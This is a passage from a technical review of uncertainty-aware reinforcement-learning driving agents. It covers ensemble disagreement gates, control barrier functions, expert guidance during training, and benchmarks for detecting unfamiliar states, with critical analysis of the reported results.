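| RPF ensemble | – | None | 1.5 ± 0.3% | 38.0 ± 1.8 s |
| EQN | None | None | 0.9 ± 0.1% | 32.0 ± 0.2 s |
| IQN | 2.0 | – | 0.2 ± 0.1% | 39.2 ± 1.0 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | None | 0.3 ± 0.1% | 47.2 ± 1.2 s |
| EQN | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 48.9 ± 1.6 s |
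| IQN | 1.0 | – | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 61.2 ± 3.4 s |
| EQN | 1.0 | None | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 71.1 ± 1.9 s |

Without any uncertainty limits, EQN crashed less than a quarter as often as DQN and took about the same time to cross the intersection. EQN drove better, but this is not evidence that disagreement detects danger, because no limit on disagreement was applied. EQN learns the distribution of returns, explores differently from DQN and averages ten networks, and any of these could have helped. The RPF ensemble also crashed less than DQN, but it took six seconds longer to cross, so greater caution may explain part of its lower collision rate.

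The effect of the epistemic limit is clearest in the two EQN rows with an aleatoric limit of 1.5. Without the epistemic limit, 0.3% of drives ended in a collision, or about 15 of the 5,000 drives across the five training runs. With it, Hoel and colleagues report no collisions, although the true rate may not be zero, and the truck took only 1.7 seconds longer on average. An aleatoric limit strict enough to eliminate the collisions by itself made drives much longer for both IQN and EQN.

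The ensemble did not help at every point of this trade-off. With an aleatoric limit of 2.0, IQN, which trains a single network, had a collision rate of 0.2% and a crossing time of 39.2 seconds. EQN with an aleatoric limit of 1.5 had about the same collision rate, but the truck took eight seconds longer to cross. In familiar traffic, the reason to use the ensemble is therefore to prevent the last few collisions. The paper gives no result for an epistemic limit alone in this scenario, so it is unclear how many collisions that limit could have prevented on its own.

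### Speeds above the training range in 2021

To test unfamiliar speeds, Hoel and colleagues started the truck close to the intersection at 7 m/s, with a clear view of the crossing road. They raised the cars' maximum desired speed in stages from 15 to 25 m/s. Desired speeds were spread evenly between 10 m/s and the maximum, so even at the highest setting a third of the cars had desired speeds within the training range.

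Without an epistemic limit, the truck controlled by the RPF ensemble crashed much more often as the cars became faster. In one drive, it crossed in front of a car approaching at 23 m/s and collided with it. With the limit on, the truck waited. Strict limits kept collisions close to zero at all speeds for both the RPF ensemble and EQN, but more drives ended in a *timeout*, meaning the truck had not crossed after 100 seconds.

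A gate that stopped the truck on every drive would also have no collisions, so the collision rate means little without the timeout rate. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives either rate as a number. In Hoel's thesis, the collision axis is labeled up to 6% for the RPF ensemble and 4% for EQN, which suggests that both agents crossed without a crash in more than 90% of drives even with no limit. If a strict limit caused timeouts in 30% of drives, for example, most of those drives would have ended without a crash even without the limit.

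Some of these timeouts may still be reasonable, because a driver who cannot judge the speed of approaching cars should wait, even though most attempts to cross would succeed. But a truck that waits 100 seconds when it could have crossed is not a practical replacement for a driver who can judge the speed. In the experiment, the limit reduced collisions but increased waiting, and the published numbers are not enough to calculate how much waiting it added per prevented collision.

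### How the prior and the ensemble size affected detection

Hoel and colleagues repeated the speed test with different prior weights β and ensemble sizes K, keeping the epistemic limit at 2. Both settings had to be large enough for the gate to identify unfamiliar speeds. These results also appear only as curves.

The fixed limit makes the comparison of prior weights hard to interpret. If the disagreement in unfamiliar states is proportional to β, reducing β from 300 to 100 with the limit kept at 2 has the same effect in those states as keeping β at 300 and raising the limit to 6. A smaller β might have worked with a lower limit. To find out, the researchers would have to set the limit separately for each β so that every gate fired equally often in familiar traffic, and then compare how many dangerous situations each gate caught.

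The number of ensemble members mainly affects how noisy the measured variance is. Suppose the true variance in some state is twice the limit, and the members' Q-values are independent and normally distributed. The measured variance then falls below the limit with a probability of 39% for three members, 12% for ten and 1% for thirty. Making decisions more often would not solve this, because every decision uses the same trained networks, and if their Q-values are close by chance in one state, they are likely to be close in the next, similar state.

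In familiar traffic, the paper describes the effect of both settings on driving as small, but its results for the RPF ensemble without a limit vary considerably:

| Prior weight β | Members K | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.0 ± 0.2% | 29.4 ± 0.3 s |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8 ± 0.4% | 32.1 ± 0.5 s |
| 300 | 10 | 1.5 ± 0.3% | 38.0 ± 1.8 s |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.8 ± 0.4% | 44.6 ± 1.0 s |
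| 300 | 3 | 3.0 ± 1.0% | 34.8 ± 1.6 s |
| 300 | 30 | 1.9 ± 0.4% | 34.6 ± 1.4 s |

Raising β from 0 to 300 halved the collisions, but the truck took almost nine seconds longer. Raising it to 1,000 slowed the truck further and did not reduce collisions further, possibly because the trainable networks could not fully cancel such strong priors. Increasing the ensemble from three to ten members also halved the collisions, but increasing it to thirty brought no further improvement in familiar traffic.

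### Could a simple range check do the same?

Almost all the unfamiliar situations in these studies differ from the training traffic in the speed or direction of a vehicle. A program could detect such differences without neural networks by recording the range of each input during training and flagging any later value outside that range.

This would have been easy in the highway study. Before passing the state to the network, the program divided each car's speed relative to the truck by 20 m/s, the difference between the highest and lowest desired speeds in training. Hoel and colleagues designed this scaling to keep all inputs between −1 and 1. The following values, calculated for a truck driving at 25 m/s, show that the scaled speeds of the unfamiliar vehicles all fall outside that range.

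| Other vehicle | Speed relative to the truck | Network input |
|---|---|---|
| Car at 15 m/s (slowest in training) | −10 m/s | −0.5 |
| Car at 35 m/s (fastest in training) | 10 m/s | 0.5 |
| Stopped vehicle | −25 m/s | −1.25 |
| Car at 55 m/s | 30 m/s | 1.5 |
| Oncoming car at 15 to 35 m/s | −40 to −60 m/s | −2 to −3 |

A rule that raised an alarm for any input outside −1 to 1 would have detected all three situations as soon as the vehicle came into view. However, it would stop detecting the stopped vehicle once the truck slowed to 20 m/s, because the input would then return to the normal range. Checking each car's own speed would avoid this problem. The same kind of check would detect cars at 20 m/s after training at 8 to 12 m/s, or at 25 m/s after training at up to 15 m/s.

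Extreme inputs are also the easiest kind of novelty for an ensemble to detect. The networks in these studies are piecewise linear functions of their inputs, so the outputs of the random priors generally keep growing as an input moves far beyond its usual range. Consistent with this, the oncoming vehicles had the inputs furthest outside the range and raised c_v the most. Good results on such tests do not show that the ensemble would detect an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values.

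None of the three studies compares the ensemble with a range check, so they do not show that the ensemble is better at detecting unfamiliar speeds. A range check, however, could not have distinguished between actions in the same state, as the ensemble did when it rejected the lane change in front of the speeding car but accepted gentle braking. Nor could it have prevented the collisions in familiar traffic, where all the inputs were within their training ranges.

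Those collisions in familiar traffic are therefore stronger evidence for the ensemble than the more striking tests with speeding cars. The 2021 result is the more convincing of the two because its fallback could not brake harder than the agent and its score did not depend on the mean. But it is based on only about 15 collisions, and it also required a limit on aleatoric uncertainty.

A more demanding test would use new combinations of familiar values. At the occluded intersection, for example, the cars went straight or turned right. If a car turned left, its position, speed and heading could each stay within the ranges from training, yet it would follow a path the agent had never seen. A range check would not flag the car, so an alarm from the ensemble would show an advantage over the range check.

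### What the simulations leave out

The agents received the exact position and speed of every visible vehicle. Real sensor readings contain errors, and Hoel and colleagues leave the effect of sensor noise to future work. Noise could raise the scores in ordinary traffic and cause false alarms, or it could hide an unfamiliar situation, for instance if the tracking software reported a speed of 15 m/s for a stationary vehicle.

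In both intersection studies, the other cars approached only on the crossing road, so none drove behind the ego vehicle. Sudden braking therefore could not cause a rear-end collision, and a false alarm before the intersection only caused a delay. This favours any gate that responds to uncertainty by stopping. Because the crossing cars in the 2021 study also ignored the truck, its collision rates and the number of collisions prevented would not apply to real roads, but the comparison between agents is still informative.

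### Other simulators and real vehicles

Li and colleagues tested an ensemble with bootstrapping and priors in a different simulator, Highway-Env. They used the uncertainty to adjust safety constraints rather than to trigger a fixed fallback, so their study does not replicate the gate. But one of their cases resembles the stopped vehicle on the highway. Three stationary vehicles from an accident blocked a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights. The uncertainty rose sharply as the ego vehicle approached, fell once the ego vehicle passed the first of them, and rose again near the third. The ego vehicle steered around all three and reached its destination.

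This supports the idea that such ensembles also respond to stationary obstacles in other simulators. But a moving car came close to the ego vehicle each time the uncertainty rose, and the published score adds the predicted randomness of the outcome to the disagreement between ensemble members, so the rise could reflect a dangerous situation as well as an unfamiliar one. This is also only a single example, like the highway cases.

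Li and colleagues also varied the ensemble size. Going from three to five members noticeably improved the success rate and reduced collisions and other violations, but seven or ten members brought no consistent further gain. These results measure how well the complete system drove, not how well the ensemble detected unfamiliar traffic, so five members may be enough for their system but too few for a gate with a hard limit.

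Abouelazm and colleagues used another simulator, CARLA, and trained their agent on sensor data instead of exact positions. Their agent used disagreement only to request expert help during training, so the results do not show whether a trained agent would recognise unfamiliar traffic from sensor data.

All these studies took place in simulation. Hoel places transfer to real vehicles outside the scope of his thesis, and in 2021 Hoel and colleagues planned to test EQN in more scenarios and other simulators before trying it on the road. Hoel and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Abouelazm and colleagues report no tests in a real vehicle and no independent repetition of the three experiments. Other groups have studied similar gates. Li and colleagues cite *Confidence-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Cao and colleagues, 2022) and a 2023 highway study by Yang and colleagues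 as methods that switch to a backup policy at an uncertainty threshold. They criticise such methods as often specific to one scenario and sensitive to hand-chosen thresholds.

Hoel and colleagues published the code for the highway and 2021 studies. Other researchers could use it to repeat the experiments, report the missing collision and timeout rates, and add a range check for comparison.

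## Graded responses: adjusting safety constraints and asking an expert

A gate with a fixed threshold can respond very differently to nearly identical scores. On the highway, where the threshold was 0.02, it accepted an action with a c_v of 0.019 and blocked one with 0.021, and a blocked action could mean braking at 4 m/s² instead of driving on. A suitable threshold also depends on the task, and at the 2020 intersection it was ten times higher. *Uncertainty-Aware Safety-Critical Decision and Control for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that fallbacks such as braking can slow traffic. One alternative is to make the response grow with the uncertainty. Another is to use the uncertainty during training, so that the trained agent needs less protection.

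Hoel and colleagues proposed a graded signal in the 2020 highway paper itself:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{c_v(s,a) - c_v^{\min}}{c_v^{\text{safe}} - c_v^{\min}}$$

Here c_v^safe is the old threshold and c_v^min is the lowest uncertainty the designer expects. The maximum confidence is 1, and values below 0 count as unsafe. If c_v^min is 0.01, the gentle braking next to the speeding car (c_v of 0.015) has a confidence of 0.5, and a lane change with a c_v of 0.025 has a confidence of −0.5.

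The formula only rescales c_v, so it adds no information and still requires a threshold. Its output is meant as input to a more advanced safety function, such as a planner that keeps a larger gap when the value is 0.5 than when it is 0.9. Hoel and colleagues did not build or test such a planner.

### A safety rule that changes with uncertainty

Li and colleagues tested a graded response in their 2026 system, RUDC (Risk-sensitive and Uncertainty-aware Decision-making and Control). It extends Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard method in which one network, the actor, proposes an action and value networks, called critics, estimate its return. The action consists of an acceleration and a steering angle, both continuous. RUDC makes ten decisions a second:

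1. The actor proposes an action.
2. Five critics, each with a fixed prior network, predict the distribution of its return.
3. The program combines the critics' disagreement and the predicted randomness into one score, σ.
4. The score sets how strictly a safety rule applies at this moment.
5. The vehicle takes the action closest to the proposal that satisfies the rule and the limits on acceleration and steering.

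The combined score, σ, is the square root of the sum of the two variances. If disagreement contributes a standard deviation of 3 and randomness contributes 4, σ is 5. In the 2025 version, Yu and colleagues instead took a weighted average of the two standard deviations, which would lie between 3 and 4 in this example. They gave more weight to whichever part was high compared with its own recent values.

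The safety rule is a *control barrier function*, which limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. For each surrounding vehicle, Li and colleagues define the margin as

$$h = (\text{distance})^2 - d^2$$

where d is the smallest acceptable distance between the two vehicles' centres, including a buffer. The margin is positive when the vehicles are far enough apart and zero at the limit. The basic rule requires the next margin to satisfy

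$$h_{k+1} \ge (1 - \lambda)\, h_k$$

With λ = 0.1, the value used in one version of RUDC, the margin may shrink by at most 10% per step. Suppose d is 5 metres. At a distance of 10 metres, the margin is 75 and may fall to 67.5, so the vehicles may come 0.38 metres closer in a tenth of a second. At 6 metres, they may come only 0.09 metres closer, and at 5 metres, no closer. A vehicle that starts with a positive margin and always obeys the rule therefore never crosses the limit, which is why control engineers call the set of states with h ≥ 0 *forward invariant*.

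Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards, so the program has to predict the next margin from both speed and acceleration. RUDC-T does this with a truncated Taylor series, while RUDC-E uses a related rule with two adjustable rates. Both assume that other vehicles keep their current velocity. A small network, trained on 200,000 steps of random driving, predicts the error in the forecast, and the program adds this correction, ŵ, to the forecast change in the margin, Δh. The full rule is

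$$\Delta h + \hat w + \delta(\sigma) + \lambda h \ge 0$$

The term δ(σ) makes the response graded:

$$\delta(\sigma) = \begin{cases} \eta(\sigma_\ell - \sigma) & \text{if } \sigma < \sigma_h \\ \eta(\sigma_\ell - \sigma_h) - 2\eta(\sigma - \sigma_h) & \text{if } \sigma \ge \sigma_h \end{cases}$$

The constants σ_ℓ and σ_h are the 95th and 97.5th percentiles of the uncertainty scores, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment δ is positive and loosens the rule when the score is below σ_ℓ, but becomes negative and tightens the rule when the score is higher. The tightening is twice as steep once the score passes σ_h.

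For example, suppose η = 1, σ_ℓ = 8 and σ_h = 9. A score of 6 gives δ = 2, and at a distance of 6 metres the vehicles may come 0.26 metres closer in one step instead of 0.09. A score of 9.5 gives δ = −2, and the ego vehicle has to move away from the other vehicle.

RUDC still has thresholds, but a score slightly above or below σ_ℓ changes the rule only slightly. Percentiles adjust to the scale of the rewards, unlike a fixed number, but they do not identify which scores are dangerous. In the traffic used to compute them, the rule is looser than the basic one 95% of the time and tighter 5% of the time, whether that traffic is easy or difficult.

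### Results at an intersection without traffic lights

Li and colleagues compared RUDC with other methods in the simulator Highway-Env. In one test, the ego vehicle drove to a random destination in traffic of about 20 vehicles per kilometre. In the other, it turned left through traffic of about 30 vehicles per kilometre. A drive counted as a violation if it ended in a collision or a breach of traffic rules, and as frozen if the vehicle made too little progress and ran out of time.

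| Method | Random: success | Random: violation | Random: frozen | Left turn: success | Left turn: violation | Left turn: frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 75.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 61.3% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Recovery RL | 43.0% | 15.0% | 42.0% | 36.9% | 15.8% | 47.3% |
| Unrolling Safety Layer | 88.5% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| RUDC-T | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |
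| RUDC-E | 91.7% | 5.8% | 2.9% | 87.1% | 8.8% | 4.1% |

Both versions of RUDC had the highest success rates and the fewest violations. They also drove more slowly. On random destinations, RUDC-T averaged 7.3 m/s, compared with 8.5 m/s for SAC. The strongest competitor, Unrolling Safety Layer, repeatedly adjusts the proposed action to lower its predicted safety cost. It succeeded almost as often as RUDC-T but had more than twice as many violations.

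*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) trains a safety critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future violation, and hands control to a recovery policy when that probability passes a threshold. Li and colleagues attribute the method's frozen drives (42.0%) to this rigid switch. Because the critic estimates danger rather than uncertainty, and a familiar situation can still be dangerous, this result does not show how a gate based on disagreement would have performed.

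The threshold may also have been too strict. In the original method, a violation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so a limit of 0.2 means a 20% chance of a violation, ignoring discounting. Li and colleagues also used 0.2, but in their version a collision has a cost of 5 and driving close to another vehicle adds more. A 4% chance of a collision is therefore enough to reach the limit. Thananjeyan and colleagues reported that their method balanced task success and violations better than earlier methods, including on a physical robot, so switching does not inevitably cause freezing.

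### How much the uncertainty term adds

RUDC differs from SAC in several ways, and Li and colleagues measured the effect of some of these differences by removing them. The table gives the results for random destinations.

| Version | Success | Violation | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble SAC, no safety rule | 78.9% | 15.2% | 5.9% |
| RUDC without the safety rule | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| Fixed safety rule (as in RUDC-T) | 9.2% | 4.6% | 86.2% |
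| Complete RUDC-T | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement in success does not depend on the safety rule. Without it, RUDC succeeded in 89.4% of drives, 14 percentage points more than SAC, compared with a 17-point gain for the complete system. This version still learns the distribution of returns and chooses actions by their worst outcomes, but it does not act on its uncertainty score. Adding the safety rule mainly reduced violations, from 10.1% to 4.5%, and from 15.5% to 7.9% on dense left turns.

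The fixed rule prevented about as many violations as the adjustable one, but under it the vehicle hardly ever reached its destination. Li and colleagues conclude that adapting the rule to uncertainty resolves this deadlock. The comparison does not establish that, because δ is usually positive, which also makes the adjustable rule looser on average. A fixed rule with the same average looseness might have let the vehicle reach its destination just as often. Li and colleagues did not test such a rule, or one that assigns the values of δ to situations at random.

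The fixed rule may also have been unusually strict. Li and colleagues searched for the RUDC-E settings with the fewest violations, and they describe the RUDC-T search as similar. Such a search favours settings that keep the vehicle still. To find out whether uncertainty helps, the researchers would have to tune the fixed rule for both high success and few violations, then compare it with RUDC.

### When the loosened rule permits a step outside

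Li and colleagues describe the rule as adjusting its strictness "while maintaining safety guarantees". The usual argument for such a guarantee is that the margin cannot become negative, because at h = 0 the rule requires the next margin to be at least 0. With the extra term, and assuming the correction ŵ is accurate, the rule requires only

$$h_{k+1} \ge (1 - \lambda)\, h_k - \delta(\sigma)$$

At h = 0 and δ = 2, the next margin can fall to −2, so the vehicle can leave the safe set while obeying the rule, even when the critics are confident. If δ stays at 2 and λ is 0.1, the permitted margin keeps falling towards −δ/λ = −20, which is a distance of 2.2 metres in the example with d = 5 metres. If the vehicles touch at 4 metres, where the margin is −9, the rule would permit a collision after six steps, or 0.6 seconds.

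A weaker guarantee is still possible. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) covers disturbances that push a system out of its safe set, including under linear rules like this one. Like the earlier paper, *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) describes how a controller can keep the system inside a somewhat larger set if the disturbance is bounded. The loosening term can be treated as the disturbance because it never exceeds ησ_ℓ. The vehicle then stays where h ≥ −ησ_ℓ/λ, provided that the forecasts are accurate and the vehicle can always carry out a permitted action.

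Whether this larger set is free of collisions depends on the buffer. In the example, a buffer of 1 metre allows a constant δ of at most 0.9, because −0.9/0.1 = −9. Li and colleagues do not make this calculation, and their table of settings lists neither η nor the buffer size.

Li and colleagues do acknowledge another gap, concerning the limits on braking and steering, which they leave to future work. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives an example of a system at the edge of its safe set that leaves the set whatever the controller does, because no permitted input is strong enough. The remedy is to find a smaller set inside the first, where the available inputs can always keep the system safe. A car approaching a stationary vehicle would have to start braking while it still has room to stop.

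The fixed rule had no loosening term, yet 4.6% of its drives ended in a violation, so loosening cannot be the only cause of failures. Weak brakes, wrong forecasts of other vehicles' movements and errors in the correction network could all contribute.

Loosening the safety rule also makes a missed warning more serious. With a hard gate, the agent's action is left unchanged when an unfamiliar situation gets a low uncertainty score. In RUDC, the same low score also relaxes the safety rule, and a score of zero relaxes it most. A fixed safety rule does not depend on the critics, so it can still intervene when they are all wrong in the same way. Engineers could preserve this protection by letting high uncertainty tighten the rule and limiting how far low uncertainty can loosen it, using a limit they have checked.

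### Asking an expert during training

During training, Abouelazm and colleagues' agent uses its uncertainty to decide when to ask an expert for help. The expert is the CARLA simulator's traffic controller, which follows fixed rules and, unlike the agent, has access to the exact state of all vehicles. It is available only during training.

The agent asks for help if its epistemic or aleatoric score exceeds a chosen percentile of that score's recent values. As the agent learns and its scores fall, most new values lie below the older ones, so it asks less often. But once the scores level off, a roughly constant share of them will exceed the percentile, no matter how well the agent drives. A limit on the total amount of help and a waiting period between requests prevent overuse.

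After each request, the expert drives for several steps, and then the agent must drive alone for several steps. The agent stores the expert's actions and their rewards with its own experience and learns from both. In an optional variant, the agent can take over early if, based on its critics' estimates, its own action is probably better than the expert's. If the critics' CVaR estimates average 6 for the agent's action and 5 for the expert's, with a standard deviation of 1 for each, the estimated probability that the agent's action is better is 76%. The probability required for taking over falls with every step of help.

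The table shows success rates at two traffic densities, given as fractions of the simulator's maximum, with disagreement measured by CVaR.

| Training | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No expert (IQN) | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| Help for 1 step, 50% budget | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| Help for 5 steps, 25% budget | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| Help for 5 steps, 50% budget | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| Help for 5 steps, 75% budget | 64.2% | 47.1% |

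Asking the expert for help with a single step brought no clear benefit. Abouelazm and colleagues argue that one corrected action does not show the agent a whole manoeuvre. Too much help made the agent perform worse than one trained without an expert. Letting the agent take over early raised the success rate to 72.1% and 59.3% with the 75% budget, but slightly reduced it with the best budget, 50%.

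The best setting improved success by five to seven percentage points, but results varied considerably from run to run. The experiment does not show that uncertainty is a good signal for choosing when to ask the expert. The expert may have helped by adding competent driving to the agent's memory, regardless of when it intervened. A comparison with five-step blocks of expert driving at random times, using the same budget, would separate the effect of timing from the effect of the added experience.

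Abouelazm and colleagues also tested a hard switch on the trained agent. The vehicle slowed to a stop whenever its aleatoric score exceeded the 90th percentile from a set of validation drives. For the best agent, this raised success from 73.5% to 76.1% at the lower density and from 60.7% to 67.2% at the higher one. In the densest traffic, the switch raised success slightly more than the expert had. Because it responded to aleatoric uncertainty rather than ensemble disagreement, the result is not evidence for an epistemic gate, but it shows that a hard threshold can work well when it is set from suitable validation data.

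### Weighting a teacher's guidance

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) tests graded help in simulated highway driving. A teacher policy sees every vehicle, while a student policy sees noisy data with some vehicles missing. The student learns from its own rewards and by imitating the teacher, and an uncertainty score sets the weight on imitation between 0.01 and 0.5.

The score comes from five *dynamics models*, networks that predict the student's next observation from its recent observations and action. They do not predict returns, so their disagreement concerns only what the student will see next. During the first 800 training steps, the program records the scores and uses their 10th and 90th percentiles as the ends of the scale.

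In the hardest test, each nearby vehicle had a 50% chance of disappearing from the data at every step. Haklidir trained every method three times and compared the returns.

| Weight of the teacher's guidance | Mean return | Spread across runs (% of mean) | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 75.2 | 16.8% | 61.7 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 96.2 | 29.8% | 55.6 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 105.6 | 22.2% | 74.7 |
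| Set by disagreement | 89.2 | 13.3% | 72.5 |
| Steady decrease from 0.5 to 0.01 | 116.5 | 8.9% | 103.3 |

The steady decrease had the best result in every column, even though it needs no ensemble. The weight set by disagreement fell to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps and stayed there, so in practice it was also a schedule, but one that ended the guidance early. Haklidir therefore attributes the small spread across runs to the strong guidance at the start, not to continued adaptation.

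The weight fell because the models agreed even when half the vehicles were hidden. A hidden vehicle appears as zeros in both the models' inputs and the observations they learn to predict, so the models can agree without any information about where the vehicle is. Haklidir calls this "observability blindness" and proposes training the models to predict the complete traffic state instead, but has not tested the change.

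That change may not be enough. Suppose a hidden car is equally likely to be in either of two lanes, given everything the student has seen. With enough data, all five models will again agree, because each will predict the average of the two positions. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so disagreement between the models doesn't measure it. Models that predict a whole distribution of positions could represent it.

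With a quarter of the vehicles hidden, Haklidir also compared a graded weight with a hard switch between the minimum and maximum weights. The return was 126.6 with the graded weight, 122.4 with the switch and 117.0 with a fixed weight of 0.1. This directly tests the complaint about hard thresholds, though only in training. The graded version's small advantage could easily be chance, because each figure comes from a single run and results can vary far more than this between runs. In the hardest test, the same method with the same random seed had a return of 98.8 in one experiment and 134.0 in another.

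### Adding uncertain situations to the simulator

Hoel and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may be even more useful for improving training than for restricting the trained agent. Their 2020 paper proposes generating more training drives in situations where the agent is uncertain. It also proposes running the agent's networks on real traffic and adding situations with high uncertainty scores to the simulator, which might otherwise never produce them.

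The highway paper leaves both ideas to future work, and Hoel and colleagues' 2021 paper again mentions adding uncertain situations to the training only as a potential use. Neither study retrains an agent on the situations it found uncertain, so neither shows that this would reduce collisions. Marvi and colleagues come closer to the first idea by rewarding simulated vehicles for making their neighbours uncertain, but those vehicles can create only traffic that the simulator allows.

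*Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) describes a program that also chooses training situations automatically, but without an ensemble. The program keeps scenarios from which the agent can still learn, changes them slightly to create new ones, and trains the agent more often on the most useful. It estimates usefulness from errors in the agent's value estimates, and measuring these errors requires the agent to drive the scenario and receive rewards. Measuring ensemble disagreement requires neither, so engineers could do it for recordings of human drivers.

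A fair test would add the same number of recorded situations to two simulators, chosen by disagreement for one and at random for the other, and then compare the retrained agents on new traffic. Even if choosing by disagreement worked better, it would miss unfamiliar situations on which the networks agree. Engineers would need another way to find those, such as reviewing crashes and near misses in which disagreement stayed low.

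## How reliably disagreement detects unfamiliar situations

The simulations with stopped, oncoming and speeding vehicles tested whether disagreement detects unfamiliar traffic, but they covered only a few kinds. Researchers have run broader tests in games and simple control tasks. Ensembles did better than dropout in the early tests, but the larger benchmarks that followed left out ensembles of value networks.

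### How researchers score a detector

Researchers test a detector by labeling states as familiar or unfamiliar and counting how many of each it flags. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar states | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The *detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar states that raise an alarm, here 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of familiar states that raise one, here 10%. These benchmarks count an alarm in a familiar state as false even if the agent was about to crash, but for a gate in a vehicle, an alarm is false if the agent's action was acceptable.

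*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 80}{2 \times 80 + 90 + 20} \approx 0.59$$

F1 depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar states in the test. With 900 of each and the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would be 0.84. A detector that always raises an alarm scores 0.67 on a balanced test, so a result near that value may be worthless.

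The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) does not depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar states or on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. But a vehicle has to use a threshold, and even when the AUC is high, there may be no threshold that gives both a high detection rate and few false alarms.

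*Detection delay* is the time from the start of an unfamiliar condition to the first alarm. If there is no alarm, the benchmarks count the delay up to the end of the episode.

### New, wrong or dangerous

A new situation, a wrong value estimate and a dangerous action do not imply one another. Suppose an agent that trained only with moving traffic is driving a truck in the right-hand lane of a three-lane highway, and a broken-down car stands in the far left lane. The situation is new to the agent, and its networks may value staying in lane at 60 when the correct value is 80, because they never learned what a stopped car does. Staying in lane is still safe, so braking hard would be a mistake.

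By contrast, the traffic at the occluded intersection was familiar, yet the risk-neutral agents crashed in about 11% of drives. An agent could estimate its average return well and still drive too fast past the hidden road. Low ensemble disagreement there would have correctly indicated familiar traffic without warning of the danger.

Disagreement comes closest to measuring whether the value estimate is wrong, because it reflects how weakly the training data constrain that estimate. It does not measure the error itself, since all the ensemble members can be wrong in the same way. Most benchmarks, however, label states by whether the environment has changed, so a good result on them does not show that a gate would intervene at the right moments.

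### Early tests of ensembles against dropout

Dropout needs only one network, so it would be a good substitute for an ensemble if it detected unfamiliar states equally well. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on a small grid. The agent learned to walk from the left half to a goal in the right half, and the researchers then swapped the sides. Ensembles of ten networks disagreed more on average in the swapped grid than in the original throughout training, and adding a prior network widened the gap. With dropout, average uncertainty was sometimes lower in the swapped grid. These averages cover whole episodes, so they do not show how many individual states a threshold would detect.

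The follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), set a threshold at the mean uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation. It used a similar grid and LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft on a pad. After training, the researchers moved the grid's start and goal, or LunarLander's landing pad, progressively further from their training positions.

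| Method | F1 on the grid | F1 on LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| Ensembles | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The ensembles' scores rose as the environment differed more from training. Dropout showed no such pattern, even though the dropout networks learned their own dropout rates, which Sedlmeier and colleagues had expected to help. An ensemble with a prior network had the best LunarLander score.

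The lowest ensemble score, 0.674, came from the smallest change to the grid. If the test was roughly balanced, always raising an alarm would have scored about the same. But the labels for this test were also poor. The start and goal columns had each shifted by one, so four of the five possible columns for each had already occurred in training. In 64% of episodes (0.8 × 0.8), the agent therefore faced a combination it could have met before, but the test labelled every state in those episodes as unfamiliar.

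Even the F1 score of 0.903 would leave many false alarms. If disagreement scores in familiar states follow a normal distribution, 16% of them lie more than one standard deviation above the mean and would trigger the gate. In a balanced test, that F1 score then corresponds to a detection rate of about 95%. A vehicle that makes four decisions a second could not use a gate that fires on 16% of those made in familiar states. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many more unfamiliar states the gate would miss.

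Unlike the driving studies, these tests used ensembles whose members shared both hidden layers. Ensembles with shared layers can therefore sometimes detect novelty, though separate networks might have detected more of it.

In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) added DropConnect, which switches off random connections in a network instead of whole units. They trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, swing up a pendulum and play the video game Pong. Then they changed physical quantities such as gravity or pole length, or corrupted the Pong images, and kept only the versions in which the trained agent failed. The table gives the highest AUC each method reached in any trial.

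| Task | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Pendulum | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.619 |
| Pong | not tested | 0.828 | 0.910 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles work best overall, but the evidence is mixed. Each figure comes from the change and the trial that suited the method best. With the pole four times as long, the average AUC over five trials was 0.883 for the ensemble and 0.880 for DropConnect, which is practically equal. In Pong, the ensemble was much better at detecting blurred images, while DropConnect was slightly ahead on weaker noise. On the pendulum, the ensemble came last. That task used a different learning algorithm with continuous actions, and they suspect that the algorithm affects detection. The ensemble's clearest advantage was that its results varied less from trial to trial.

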